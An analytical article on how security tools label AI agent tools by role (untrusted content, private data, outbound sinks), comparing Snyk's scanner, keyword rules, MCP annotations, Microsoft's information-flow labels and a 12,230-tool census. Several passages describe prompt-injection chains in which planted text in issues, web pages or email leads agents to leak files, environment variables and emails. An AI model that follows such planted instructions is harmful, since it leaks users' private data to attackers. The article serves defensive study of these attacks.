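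Two other skills scored 0.80. The skill in Snyk's *source-code-scanning* (2026) searches GitHub repositories for exposed passwords and looks up known flaws in public databases. The one in Snyk's *ln-761-secret-scanner* (2026) downloads reference files from one named repository and uses them to guide its search for secrets. The skill in Snyk's *github-scanning* (2026), which reads issues, pull requests and discussions, scored 0.90.

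The gap between 0.70 and 0.90 makes some sense. Anyone can write an issue on a public repository, as the attacker did in the GitHub exploit. An alert contains mostly text from the checking software, which should leave an attacker less room for instructions, although file paths can come from outsiders. The 0.80 for `ln-761-secret-scanner` is harder to explain this way. Only someone who controls the named repository can change its files, so a stranger has less opportunity to attack this skill than one that reads any public repository, yet both received 0.80. Snyk justifies the score by saying that public content from GitHub can influence the agent, without addressing who can write that content.

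The label can also extend beyond GitHub. The skill in Snyk's *scv-scan* (2026) checks the code of *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain. Snyk gave it a score of 0.80 because it reads the files of the project it is asked to check, which Snyk describes as arbitrary, untrusted code. That warning is reasonable if the code came from a stranger, but the same reasoning would apply to almost any programming assistant that opens a project's files. If nearly every tool receives the label, it does little to distinguish the risky ones.

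The differences in score did not change the warning's severity. Snyk rated W011 as medium for all of these skills and for the one in Snyk's *slowmist-agent-security-framework* (2026), which scored 1.00 because it reads any repository or web address that a user supplies. The scores would matter to a company that set its own threshold. At 0.75, for example, it would ignore the warnings about the two alert readers and keep the others.

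These audits are only an illustration, because there are just a handful of them, with one per skill and no correct answers to compare them with. They also date from different days between February and May 2026, so changes to Snyk's labeller could explain some of the differences. The scores can't be converted to the scale for MCP servers by reading 0.70 as 700, because Snyk warns that skills have their own severity ranges.

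### How accurate are the labels?

Snyk gives no precision or recall for its role labels in its November 2026 documentation, in its guides to Agent Scan or in the August 2025 statement about AI classifiers. It does report that one in seven developers with MCP servers had at least one security finding, and one in 12 had a high or critical one. It also reports 392 confirmed cases of prompt injection in tool descriptions, which suggest that many of the scanner's alarms about hidden instructions are real. These figures show how often the scanner raises an alarm, but not how many dangerous tools it misses. The confirmed prompt injections are also no evidence that it correctly tells sinks from harmless tools.

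Outsiders could try to measure this by submitting tools with known roles. The current labels would be difficult to test in full, since the documentation lists no score for sinks. A large test would also need Snyk's cooperation, because Snyk treats large-scale scanning through the standard service as abuse and blocks the accounts. It offers separate access to people who want to include its results in their own projects. A smaller test might still be informative, since random samples of 100 labels exposed CoDoC's errors.

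## Labels from fixed rules and from developers' own declarations

Tools can be labelled without a language model. One method is a short list of rules that, unlike Snyk's hidden classifier, anyone can read and run by hand. For example, a rule might label any tool with "bash" in its name as able to run commands. Another method uses the annotations in which developers declare how their own tools behave.

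### Keyword rules

Zeph, an open-source agent project, publishes its complete rules in version 0.18.5 of its MCP client. The function `infer_security_meta` searches a tool's name for certain fragments and ignores the description and input schema. Each match adds a capability, and the tool's sensitivity is the highest level any match produces.

| The name contains | Capability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
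| `write`, `delete`, `move` or `copy` | Write files | Medium |
| `read` or `cat`, and also `file`, `dir`, `path` or `folder` | Read files | Low |
| `create`, and also `file`, `dir` or `folder` | Write files | Medium |
| `shell`, `bash` or `exec` | Run commands | High |
| `fetch`, `http`, `request`, `scrape` or `curl` | Use the network | Medium |
| `memory`, and also `save`, `write` or `store` | Write to memory | Medium |
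| `sql` or `database` | Read a database | Medium |
| None of these | None | Low |

The rules leave out "get", "list" and "search" because those verbs appear in many tools that have nothing to do with files. Whoever runs the agent can use a configuration file to override any result.

These capabilities only partly correspond to roles. A tool that reads files is probably a private-data tool, but one that uses the network could be an untrusted-content tool, a sink or both. The sensitivity level doesn't identify private data either, since `read_file` gets "low", the same as a tool that matches nothing, while `write_file` gets "medium".

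Matching fragments also produces some odd results. `create_pull_request` counts as a network tool because its name contains "request", a keyword meant for web requests. The network label happens to suit this tool, which is a sink, but `remove_label` counts as a tool that writes files because "remove" contains "move". A tool named `read_direct_messages` would count as reading files because "direct" begins with "dir".

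The rules would not have helped much with the GitHub exploit. `list_issues`, which brought in the attacker's text, matches none of them. Neither does `get_file_contents`, which can open private code, because its name contains "file" but not "read" or "cat".

Rules that also searched the input schema would catch more tools. A parameter called `url` suggests that a tool reaches the network, even if the developer renamed the tool from `fetch` to `open_page`. But parameter names can be ambiguous too, since `query` could hold search terms for the web or for the user's own database.

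### A hand-written table

Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates coding agents, labels tools using a table written by people. Its *Lethal-trifecta security model* gives each known tool up to three labels: private data, untrusted input and external communication. Bernstein will not start an agent whose tools together have all three labels. A tool missing from the table gets all three, the opposite of Zeph's default.

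Some entries are debatable. The table marks `shell.exec`, which runs system commands, as private data and external communication but not as untrusted input, although a command can download a web page. It marks `fs.read`, which reads files, only as private data, but Bernstein's examples of untrusted input include the README of a software package the project has downloaded, and an agent could open that file with `fs.read`.

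Bernstein's *Tool capability matrix and the lethal-trifecta check* also includes a sample report that labels `gh.issue_comment` as having access to private data, while the table labels the similar tool `github.post_comment` as having none. Hand-written labels can evidently be inconsistent, though anyone can see and correct the inconsistency.

### Five tools by hand

Suppose an agent has these five tools:

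- `read_file` opens the user's own documents.
- `web_search` sends a query to a search company and returns extracts from web pages.
- `update_issue` edits an issue on a public GitHub repository and returns its full text, including anything an outsider wrote there earlier.
- `send_mail` writes to any address and returns only a confirmation.
- `get_time` returns the time.

| Tool | Actual roles | Zeph's rules | Bernstein's table |
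|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Private data | Reads files | Private data |
| `web_search` | Untrusted content | No match | Untrusted content, sink |
| `update_issue` | Untrusted content, sink | No match | No entry, so all three |
| `send_mail` | Sink | No match | No entry, so all three |
| `get_time` | None | No match | No entry, so all three |

Bernstein treats `web_search` as a sink because the query leaves the machine. An attacker usually can't read search queries, so the tool doesn't fit the narrower definition of a sink as a tool that can send data to an attacker. A company that wants to keep its data from every third party would have good reason to prefer Bernstein's broader definition.

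`update_issue` is difficult to label for a different reason. Its name suggests that it only writes, so a person could easily overlook the old text it returns. Bernstein labels it correctly only because the tool has no entry. If someone added one by copying the entry for `github.post_issue`, which has only the external communication label, `update_issue` would lose its untrusted-content label.

The five tools have five true labels in total. If "reads files" counts as a private-data label, Zeph's rules assign one label, which is correct, so their precision is 1/1 and their recall is 1/5. Bernstein's table assigns 12 labels, including all five true ones, so its precision is 5/12 and its recall is 5/5. These scores are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary tools, since several of the five are deliberately hard, but they show the effect of the two defaults.

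The defaults matter even more for toxic flows. The agent actually has 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 candidate paths, but Zeph's labels give 0 × 1 × 0 = 0 and Bernstein's give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Bernstein would rightly block this agent from starting, but it would also block one whose only tool was `get_time`. Correct entries for the three missing tools would reduce the 64 paths to 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. Two of those six would still be false because Bernstein would count `web_search` as a sink.

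The table also covers 19 *adapters*, which connect Bernstein to coding agents such as Claude and Codex. Bernstein's cautious defaults give 16 of the adapters all three labels, so users have to restrict those agents or relax the check to run them. The recommended starting mode for a new custom plan with unfamiliar tools only records warnings, which gives users time to write the missing entries but doesn't stop an attack in the meantime.

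### Why use rules at all?

Rules produce the same label every time, and a reviewer can trace a wrong label to the line that caused it. Zeph's code includes tests that anyone can rerun, such as one confirming that `get_weather` doesn't receive file access. Bernstein checks its table before the agent starts, so nothing the agent reads later can change the decision. Rules like these are also hard to manipulate, because they ignore persuasive text in a tool's description.

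But the developer still chooses the name. Renaming `run_bash` to `run_task` removes the only fragment that Zeph's rules would have matched, without changing what the tool does. Bernstein gives all three labels to a tool with an unfamiliar name, so renaming would backfire there unless the new name matched that of a harmless tool in the table.

### What developers can declare in MCP

Annotations could spare a scanner from guessing by name. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, part of the protocol's official Python software, defines the following hints, which can each be true or false:

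| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | None |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes and not just additions | True | None of the three, but close to Snyk's destructive label |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True | Untrusted content, and sometimes sink |

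Developers can use another hint, `idempotentHint`, to declare that repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect. This hint is unrelated to the three roles. `destructiveHint` applies only to tools that are not read-only.

A tool with `readOnlyHint` set to true can still be a sink. The unrestricted `fetch` tool changes nothing on the user's computer, but it can send stolen text out in a web address. `openWorldHint` comes closer to describing a sink, but it doesn't distinguish a tool that receives outside text from one that sends text out.

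No hint indicates whether a tool accesses private data. An honest developer would declare both `read_file` and `get_time` read-only and closed-world, so the two tools would have identical hints even though only `read_file` opens the user's documents.

A scanner could label every open-world tool as both untrusted content and a sink. Three of the five tools are open-world (`web_search`, `update_issue` and `send_mail`), so it would assign six labels. Four of these would be correct, out of five true labels, which is a better balance of precision and recall than either set of rules achieved. But the scanner would report 3 × 0 × 3 = 0 paths, because it would miss the only private-data label.

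### Missing hints and untrusted hints

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers drawn at random from the registry and found that 1,626 of their 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no annotations. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. In a hand-picked sample, 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, largely because such samples contain many *reference servers*, which serve as examples for other developers. The study counted whether annotations were present, which does not show that they were correct.

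Even an official example server that demonstrates MCP's features had hints on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026. *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026) added hints to all 18.

The defaults are meant to keep clients safe when hints are missing. A client that follows them treats an unannotated tool as open-world and potentially destructive. They cover untrusted content and perhaps sinks, but they can't cover private data because there is no hint for it. Clients also vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

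Developers disputed the value of hints from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked how a client could use a hint that it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. They compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. MCP's documentation still states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

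The current hints give a strict client no useful information about an untrusted server. A reassuring hint, such as "read-only", could be false, and a warning, such as "open-world", only matches what the client would have assumed without it.

Hints from trusted servers are more useful. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses such hints to decide when to ask for approval. Vaughan argues that without a shared way to describe risk, an agent has to ask about everything or assume that everything is safe. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably rely on their hints. But the Model Context Protocol blog reported in March 2026 that most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it.

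### Proposals for new hints

The same blog quotes a reader of Simon Willison's newsletter who proposed three metadata labels that match the three roles: `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`. A client could refuse any session in which tools that together carried all three labels had run.

Willison (2025), in *MCP Colors*, describes a simpler scheme by Tim Kellogg. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and the agent avoids mixing the two colours. Developers can store the colour in `_meta`, MCP's field for extra information, without changing the protocol. However, ordinary clients ignore `_meta` entries they don't recognise.

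The most relevant formal proposal is SEP-1913, which Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote after both companies ran into gaps in the Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) annotations. According to a summary in the discussion of another MCP proposal, *SEP-1862*, SEP-1913 adds hints such as `sensitiveHint`, `privateHint` and `maliciousActivityHint` to the results of calls. A search tool could mark each result separately, and the client would carry the marks forward through the session. SEP-1862 would let a client check a planned call with the server before making it, so that the hints could depend on the call's arguments.

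An experimental software development kit for SEP-1913, described in kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, also lets servers declare kinds of sensitive data, such as financial records and credentials, and where a tool's inputs and outputs go. Declared destinations would make sinks much easier to identify.

Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group in April 2026 to compare these proposals, but the group can only make recommendations. SEP-1862 and SEP-1913 were still drafts then. The protocol revision of July 2026 kept the original four hints and added none for private data.

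### Microsoft's default labels

In 2026 Microsoft proposed a way to make more use of the existing hints. Its *Information-flow control* describes a system that labels data by whether it is trusted and who may see it. Anything the agent produces from several pieces of data inherits the strictest labels among them, and a separate program checks the labels before each tool call. The model can't override that program, even if planted text misleads the model.

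For servers that supply no labels, Microsoft suggests rules based on annotations:

- Always allow a read-only, closed-world tool.
- Allow a read-only, open-world tool only if all its arguments are public.
- Consider asking the user before every call to a destructive tool.

Microsoft offers these three rules as examples, and they don't cover some tools that can leak private data. `create_pull_request` and `send_mail` add something without deleting anything, so an honest developer would mark them as neither read-only nor destructive, and none of the rules would apply. Yet the GitHub attacker used a pull request to get the data out. A client would need a further rule to stop open-world tools from publishing private data.

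The results of tool calls also need labels. Microsoft suggests marking results as untrusted if the tool is open-world and as private if the tool requires authentication. It also assumes that anything in a call's arguments may reappear in the result. The authentication rule is meant to supply the private-data label that MCP's hints lack.

#### A weather tool with an API key

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes an example tool called `get_weather`, which takes a city name or zip code and has no annotations. A client applying MCP's defaults would treat the tool as potentially destructive, and under Microsoft's rules the client might ask the user to approve every call.

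Suppose the developer fixes this by declaring the tool read-only and open-world, and the tool requires an API key, which is a password that identifies a paying customer. The user asks for the weather in New York. The city's name is public, so the client allows the call. It then labels the forecast untrusted because the tool is open-world, and private because it requires a key. The private label is wrong, since every customer gets the same forecast. Labeling the forecast untrusted is cautious but defensible, because the text comes from outside.

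The mistake can affect later calls. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent with experimental support for Microsoft's system, keeps one label for everything the model has read and attaches it to each new call. If a client did this while using the annotation rules, it would label the whole context private once the model read the forecast. When the user next asked about Boston, the client would no longer treat the call's arguments as public, and would block the call or ask for approval.

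The label also depends on where the key is stored. A tool's MCP entry has no field for authentication, so a client might base the label on whether it had to log in to the server. If the server keeps the weather key in its own settings, the client connects without logging in and labels the same forecast public.

Microsoft's default can cause a more serious mistake with `read_file` than its false alarm about weather data. A file server on the user's own computer often requires no login, so the default wouldn't mark the user's documents as private. The agent could then read a file and pass its contents to a read-only web tool as "public" arguments.

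#### A private inbox

Suppose that `read_inbox` opens the user's email. It requires a login, so the default correctly labels the messages private. They should also be labeled untrusted, because anyone can send the user an email. Willison calls email a perfect source of untrusted content.

`openWorldHint` determines whether the messages get the untrusted label. A developer could reasonably set it to false because the tool reads only one person's mailbox, or to true because strangers send mail to that mailbox. The Model Context Protocol blog acknowledges that the meaning of "external" can depend on where a server runs.

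With the hint set to false, the client would treat a stranger's email as trusted. That could be dangerous under a sample policy that Microsoft gives for sending messages in Microsoft Teams. The policy allows a message if the context is trusted, even if some members of the channel aren't authorised to read the content. It is meant to let a trusted user choose to share something without letting an attacker make that choice for them. If the client wrongly trusts the email, an instruction planted in it could get the same permission as the user.

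Microsoft's full system can label data with the individual people allowed to read it, as well as "public" or "private". In one of its examples, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has emailed Alex sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them, has emailed to ask for them. The permitted readers of the two emails are {Alex, Priya} and {Alex, Marco}, so the agent needs further approval to send a reply based on both to anyone but Alex. This prevents a leak even though nobody has attacked the agent. MCP's hints cannot do this, because they contain no information about individual readers.

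### Labels from the GitHub server itself

Microsoft also worked with GitHub on a more direct solution, in which GitHub's MCP server labels its own results. It labels files and issues from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories "private" and "trusted". Users have to switch the feature on.

This solves the problem of `get_file_contents`, whose metadata is the same for public and private repositories, because the server can look up the repository's status when it handles the call. In the GitHub attack, reading the planted issue would mark the agent's context as untrusted, and reading the private code would mark it as private. A client that enforces the labels would then stop the agent from publishing anything in a public repository.

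An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can continue without interruption. Microsoft's annotation defaults would be much less convenient because they would mark every result from a server that requires a login as private, including public issues.

GitHub's labels depend on whether a repository is public or private, which doesn't prove who wrote its contents. If a company automatically copies customers' bug reports into a private repository, an attacker's report would be labeled "trusted". The owner's files in a public repository, meanwhile, count as untrusted. The server could probably base its labels on authors instead, since GitHub's lockdown mode checks whether an author can change the code.

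The labels also arrive only with the results. A client can use them to stop an attack in progress, but a scanner that inspects tools before the agent runs never receives them.

Microsoft has published a *gateway*, a program that sits between the agent and its servers and adds labels for servers that don't provide their own. But for each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its output, write a function that assigns the labels, and write or choose a policy. The agent from the first section, with 345 tools, would need 345 such functions.

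### SAMOS and labels for whole tools

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway that requires only two labels for each tool. The tool's developer, or whoever installs the server, assigns them. `read_confidentiality` is "high" if the tool reads confidential sources, and `write_confidentiality` is "low" if it writes only to places that aren't confidential. A high read label corresponds to a private-data tool, and a low write label corresponds roughly to a sink.

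SAMOS also has optional annotations for what a tool needs, such as files, commands or network addresses. These could resolve the uncertainty about `fetch_url` described in the first section. If its network annotation listed only approved news sites, and the gateway enforced the list, a scanner could classify the tool as unable to send data to an attacker's site.

SAMOS treats public data as a warning sign instead of having a separate label for untrusted content. In Ntousakis' version of the GitHub attack, the agent calls `list_issues` on a public repository, and the gateway marks the session as public. When the agent then follows the planted text and tries to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the call.

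The same rule would block a developer's honest request to fix a publicly reported bug with the help of private code. Open Edison, another gateway, intervenes later. According to Edison Watch's *OpenEdison*, it blocks a call only when the agent tries to use an external communication tool in a session that has already accessed both untrusted content and private data. The agent could therefore compare the public report with the private code, but Open Edison would stop it from opening a pull request.

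Treating public data as the warning sign also works badly for the inbox. Email is confidential, so `read_inbox` would have a high reading label, and reading a stranger's message wouldn't mark the session as public. The agent could then read other private data on the attacker's instructions. SAMOS could still prevent a leak if its policy stopped confidential data from reaching a less confidential destination.

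Labels for whole tools have the same problem with `get_file_contents` as other metadata, because the tool can read both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool return a label with each result, as GitHub's server now can, or splitting it into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. Splitting it would let a scanner label each tool in advance, but the agent would have to choose the right one.

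SAMOS assumes the tools are honest and depends on people to label them correctly. Ntousakis considers manual labelling the system's main limitation, because it may not scale and different people may label the same tool differently. The thesis proposes generating the labels automatically from source code, deployment files and the tools' observed behaviour.

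## A census of 12,230 tools labelled by a language model

Ntousakis wanted to automate labelling because people may not be able to keep up. Zhao and colleagues had already tried this in 2025, when they used a language model to label 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. They had found that rule-based methods could not reliably interpret such varied descriptions. They also measured the model's errors and ran many of the tools to check the labels. Snyk has not published either kind of check for its own labels.

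The census categories of external ingestion, privacy access and network access tools correspond to untrusted sources, private-data tools and sinks, respectively. The network access category is slightly narrower than "sink" because it includes only tools that can send arbitrary text, so a tool that could send out only a number would not qualify.

### How the labelling worked

The researchers collected 12,700 servers from two hosting sites and a public list. They kept the 2,191 that a user can start with a single standard command and connected to 1,360 of them, or 11% of the original collection. The rest needed compiling, special configuration or repairs. The study is therefore a sample of easily installed servers rather than a full census, and it probably includes few internal company systems.

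The researchers' system, MCP-SEC, then works as follows:

1. It connects to a server and saves each tool's metadata.
2. It gives all of that server's tools to the language model GPT-4o together.
3. For each tool, the model returns a summary, its reasoning and any role labels.
4. Three human reviewers check the labels with the summary and reasoning in front of them.
5. The researchers run the tools that pass in a real client, using planted test data. GPT-4o reads the chat logs to identify unsafe sequences of calls.

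Giving the model all of a server's tools at once helps it label those with vague descriptions. A tool called `search` could search the web or the user's own messages, but if the server's other tools are `list_channels` and `send_message`, it almost certainly searches a chat. But if the model gets the server's purpose wrong, it can mislabel many of the tools.

The researchers chose GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a compromise between reasoning ability and cost, after smaller models had proved too unreliable in early trials. A current model might well do better.

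### Error rates by role

| Role | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Private data | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Sink | 81.1% | 99.6% |
| Overall | 85.5% | 98.0% |

GPT-4o's main fault was assigning too many labels. Out of 1,000 tools it called sinks, the reviewers judged that 189 were not, but out of 1,000 real sinks it missed only four. Extra labels are a better error for a security scanner than missing ones, because a person can dismiss false alarms but won't see a path the scanner missed.

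Private data had the lowest recall, which fits how hard the Android students found it to agree on what counts as sensitive. Sinks had the lowest precision, even though the students had agreed fairly well about them. One likely reason is that almost every online tool sends something over the network. A weather tool sends a city's name to a weather company, and a labeller has to recognise that an attacker can't read it there.

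### How good were the correct answers?

These scores are only as good as the reviewers' judgements. The three reviewers' agreement was 0.72 on *Fleiss' kappa*, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck. If A is the share of reviewer pairs that agree, averaged over all the tools, and C is the share that would agree by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most tools lack any given role, so reviewers who answered "no" nearly every time would often agree even without assessing the tools.

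If 20% of the reviewers' answers about a role are "yes", two reviewers answering at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). A kappa of 0.72 then means real pairs agreed about 91% of the time (0.68 + 0.72 × 0.32). When one of three reviewers dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees, so 91% agreement between pairs means all three reviewers agreed on about 87 tools in 100 and split two to one on the other 13.

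By a common rule of thumb, this agreement is "substantial". But the reviewers disagreed about as often as the model gave a false label, so three different reviewers could plausibly have changed the precision figures by several points.

A bigger problem is that the reviewers read GPT-4o's summary and reasoning before they decided. People tend to stick close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people who labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model and often adopted them. When the researchers used the resulting labels as the correct answers, the model's measured performance rose significantly. People also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, at 66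 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds unaided, though the aided groups had an extra question to answer.

The comparison isn't exact, because Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers and a deliberately subjective task, while whether a tool can send an email is closer to a plain fact. Private-data labels are probably the most exposed to anchoring, because whether a list of calendar entries is "sensitive" is much more subjective.

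Anchoring probably affected the recall figures more than the precision figures. The reviewers rejected about one label in seven, so they were not approving everything GPT-4o proposed. To find a missing label, however, a reviewer had to think of a danger that the model's explanation had left out. Recall above 99% for two of the roles may partly mean that the reviewers missed the same dangers as GPT-4o. Seeing the same explanation could also have made the reviewers agree more often, so 0.72 may overstate how well they would agree independently.

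The reviewers spent 21 seconds per tool, so they can hardly have read much source code. The scores therefore mostly measure whether GPT-4o and a person reach the same conclusion from the same description. If the description is incomplete, they can agree and both be wrong.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, had annotators give their own answers before seeing the model's, to limit its influence on them. Doing this for all 12,230 tools would have been slow, but doing it for a random sample of a few hundred would have shown how much the explanations swayed the reviewers.

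### From wrong labels to wrong flows

If errors in the three roles are independent, the share of reported *triples* (combinations of one tool per role) with all three labels right is the product of the precisions, as in the first section:

0.865 × 0.854 × 0.811 ≈ 0.60.

The share of true triples that the labeller finds is

0.992 × 0.958 × 0.996 ≈ 0.95.

If a scanner reported 100 paths, about 40 would contain at least one wrong label, many more than 85.5% precision suggests. The scanner would also miss about five of every 100 real paths.

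Independence is a doubtful assumption, however. GPT-4o labels a whole server in one pass, and one developer usually writes all of its descriptions, so a misreading or a vague style can affect several labels at once. If wrong labels fell in the same triples as often as possible, 81% of the triples would be right, since the weakest role would set the limit. If wrong labels never fell in the same triple, only 53% would be right:

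1 − (0.135 + 0.146 + 0.189) = 0.53.

By the same reasoning, recall for triples is between 94.6% and 95.8%. Dependence between errors can therefore greatly change the number of false alarms but hardly affects the number of missed paths, provided the measured recall is right.

Even these limits hold only if a user's tools resemble the ones in the census. A user who installs a server on which the labeller did badly could see far worse results.

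A security team may care less about individual triples than about whether an agent has any dangerous path at all. MCP-SEC flagged 1,144 tools as sinks from their metadata. At 81.1% precision, about 216 of these labels were wrong, out of roughly 11,300 tools that were not sinks. The rate of false sinks was thus about 1.9% per harmless tool. That sounds low, but an agent with 50 tools and no real sink would have a 62% chance of at least one false sink if the errors were independent:

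1 − 0.981⁵⁰ ≈ 0.62.

This figure would be lower if the errors clustered on a few servers, because more agents would then have no mislabelled tools. Still, a scanner with this error rate would often warn people who have already removed every real sink.

### Why 5,666 tools became 1,062

On metadata alone, MCP-SEC gave at least one role to 5,666 tools (46% of the total). After the execution tests, only 1,062 (8.7%) were left, a drop of about four-fifths. Given the precision figures, wrong labels can't explain the whole drop.

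| Role | Flagged from metadata | Confirmed by execution | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | 2,652 | 487 | 18% |
| Private data | 2,121 | 406 | 19% |
| Sink | 1,144 | 190 | 17% |

The 5,666 tools carried 5,917 labels, because some tools have more than one role, and 1,083 of those labels survived. The precision that the reviewers measured suggests that about 880 of the original labels were wrong, which is less than a fifth of the 4,834 that were lost. The other 3,950 or so were probably correct labels that the researchers couldn't confirm.

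Zhao and colleagues describe several obstacles to running the tools. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens for outside services where signing up was hard, for instance because it required a credit card or a company account. Others depended on databases, desktop programs or Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. Some servers ran unreliably even when correctly set up.

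If correct labels were spread evenly across servers, the missing tokens would explain the loss of about 1,500. That leaves some 2,400 for the other obstacles and for tests that failed to trigger what the tool could do. This split is only an estimate, but the results by type of server point in the same direction. An earlier version of the paper counts the servers with flagged tools, and the later version counts those with confirmed ones:

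| Type of server and role | Servers flagged | Servers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Development and testing, private data | 55 | 32 |
| Communication and email, sink | 42 | 20 |
| Information retrieval, untrusted content | 135 | 36 |
| Communication and email, private data | 34 | 9 |
| Project management, private data | 58 | 5 |

Development tools often work on files on the user's own computer, where a researcher can plant test data without an account. Project management servers usually connect to a company's account with an outside service. GPT-4o was right about 85% of the time overall, so it is unlikely to have been wrong about private data on 53 of the 58 project management servers, and missing accounts are a much better explanation.

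The 8.7% figure is best read as a minimum, because a person who installs an email or project management server supplies the credentials that the researchers lacked. The tool then works for that person and for an attacker who misleads the agent. Correcting the 46% figure for false labels gives roughly 40%, which is probably closer to the share of these tools that have a role.

The earlier version of the paper attributes the figure of 5,666 to a unanimous vote of three models (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4), but the later version names GPT-4o as the labeller. A unanimous vote should produce fewer false labels than a single model, so if the vote produced the 5,666, the estimate of 216 false sinks is too high and wrong labels account for even less of the fall.

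Other researchers have also had difficulty running servers. Chen (2026) and eight co-authors built MCPZoo, a large collection of servers that researchers can run, because without one the field had relied on scanners tested on only a few cases. Researchers could use such a collection to check how many of the unconfirmed labels were right, although it wouldn't supply real company accounts.

### Checking two servers

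The paper also gives label counts for individual servers. Readers can check some of these against the servers' published tool lists. The row for Hacker News, a site where people post and discuss links, has nine network access tools and no ingestion tools. If these labels were correct, an agent could publish text through the server but could not read text written by strangers.

In fact, the server the paper cites only reads from Hacker News. Glama's *Hacker News MCP Server* lists nine tools for it, including `getStories`, `getComments` and `getUser`, all of them read-only. Socket's *@devabdultech/hn-mcp-server* has documentation from March 2025, before the census, with six tools, also read-only. The `search` tool accepts free text, but it sends the text to the search company Algolia, where an attacker would not normally see it. All nine tools should count as untrusted content and none as a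 sink.

The row lists 11 tools, so it may describe a different server. npm's *mcp hacker news* has exactly 11, all of them also read-only. Two of them, `getMaxItemId` and `getUpdates`, seem to return mainly identifiers, which would leave nine that return text written by strangers. If so, GPT-4o probably labelled the server correctly and somebody put the nine in the wrong column of the table. That mistake is also more plausible than GPT-4o judging that nine read-only tools can send data.

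Whatever the cause, using the row as it stands gives the wrong answer. An agent with the nine reading tools, `read_file` and `send_mail` has 9 × 1 × 1 = 9 candidate paths. Under the table's labels, none of these tools is an untrusted-content tool, so the count is 0 × 1 × 10 = 0.

The row for HAL, a server that makes web requests, is harder to explain as a slip. It shows six ingestion tools, two network access tools and none with both roles. *HAL (HTTP API Layer)*, by DeanWard, lists eight tools: seven that make different kinds of web request, and `list-secrets`, which shows the names of stored passwords and keys. `http-post` sends any text to any address and would normally return the reply, so it should have both labels. `http-get` should too, like the unrestricted `fetch`. If the server had the same eight tools during the census, `list-secrets` must have received one of the two labels, although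 it neither fetches outside text nor sends anything out.

Only 235 of the 5,666 flagged tools and 19 of the 1,062 confirmed tools had more than one role. Yet every unrestricted web fetcher should have two, and fetchers are among the most common tools. It looks as though the labeller usually considered only a tool's main purpose, and the reviewers mostly accepted that. If sinks include tools that can leak data through web addresses, recall must be well below 99.6%. Missed roles are a more serious weakness than the false alarms, because a user who removes the mail tool but keeps `fetch` would wrongly appear safe.

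HAL also shows a limit of the three roles themselves. An agent can write the name of a stored key into a request, and the server replaces the name with the real value before sending the request. The agent never sees the key, so no tool on the server clearly fits the definition of a private-data tool. But a web page could contain an instruction to post the key to an attacker's address. Unless the server restricts where keys may go, HAL can leak a secret by itself, even though the labels in the table give 6 × 0 × 2 = 0 paths.

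### Ten test attacks

The researchers also built ten chains of three tools to test whether tools with the right labels could leak data in practice. They planted instructions in outside content, gave the agent an ordinary task that required reading that content, and checked whether private data reached a place they controlled. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once.

*The Demo Site of Parasites in the Toolchain* describes the nine attacks. In one, the agent read a web page, opened a local configuration file and emailed its contents to the attacker. In another, it queried a private database and posted the results as an issue on a project management platform. A third used only email. A message in the inbox contained instructions for the agent to collect the user's past emails and send them on.

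Some of the private data came from tools that a labeller could easily overlook. One chain stole the record of the agent's recent tool calls, including the tools' outputs, and another stole the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords. The record of tool calls can contain anything the agent has read, though a description such as "list recent tool calls" makes the tool sound like a debugging feature.

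Zhao and colleagues found that chains worked better when their tools had related functions. An agent already handling email, for example, has less reason not to send a message. The number of candidate paths does not reflect this because every triple counts equally.

The choice of model mattered even more. The researchers tested one chain, `fetch` followed by `read_file` and `send_mail`, with seven models and five clients. They wrote the planted instructions in three styles (forceful, polite and encoded) and tried each five times, counting a style as effective if any attempt leaked data. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in nearly every case. Each model behaved similarly across clients.

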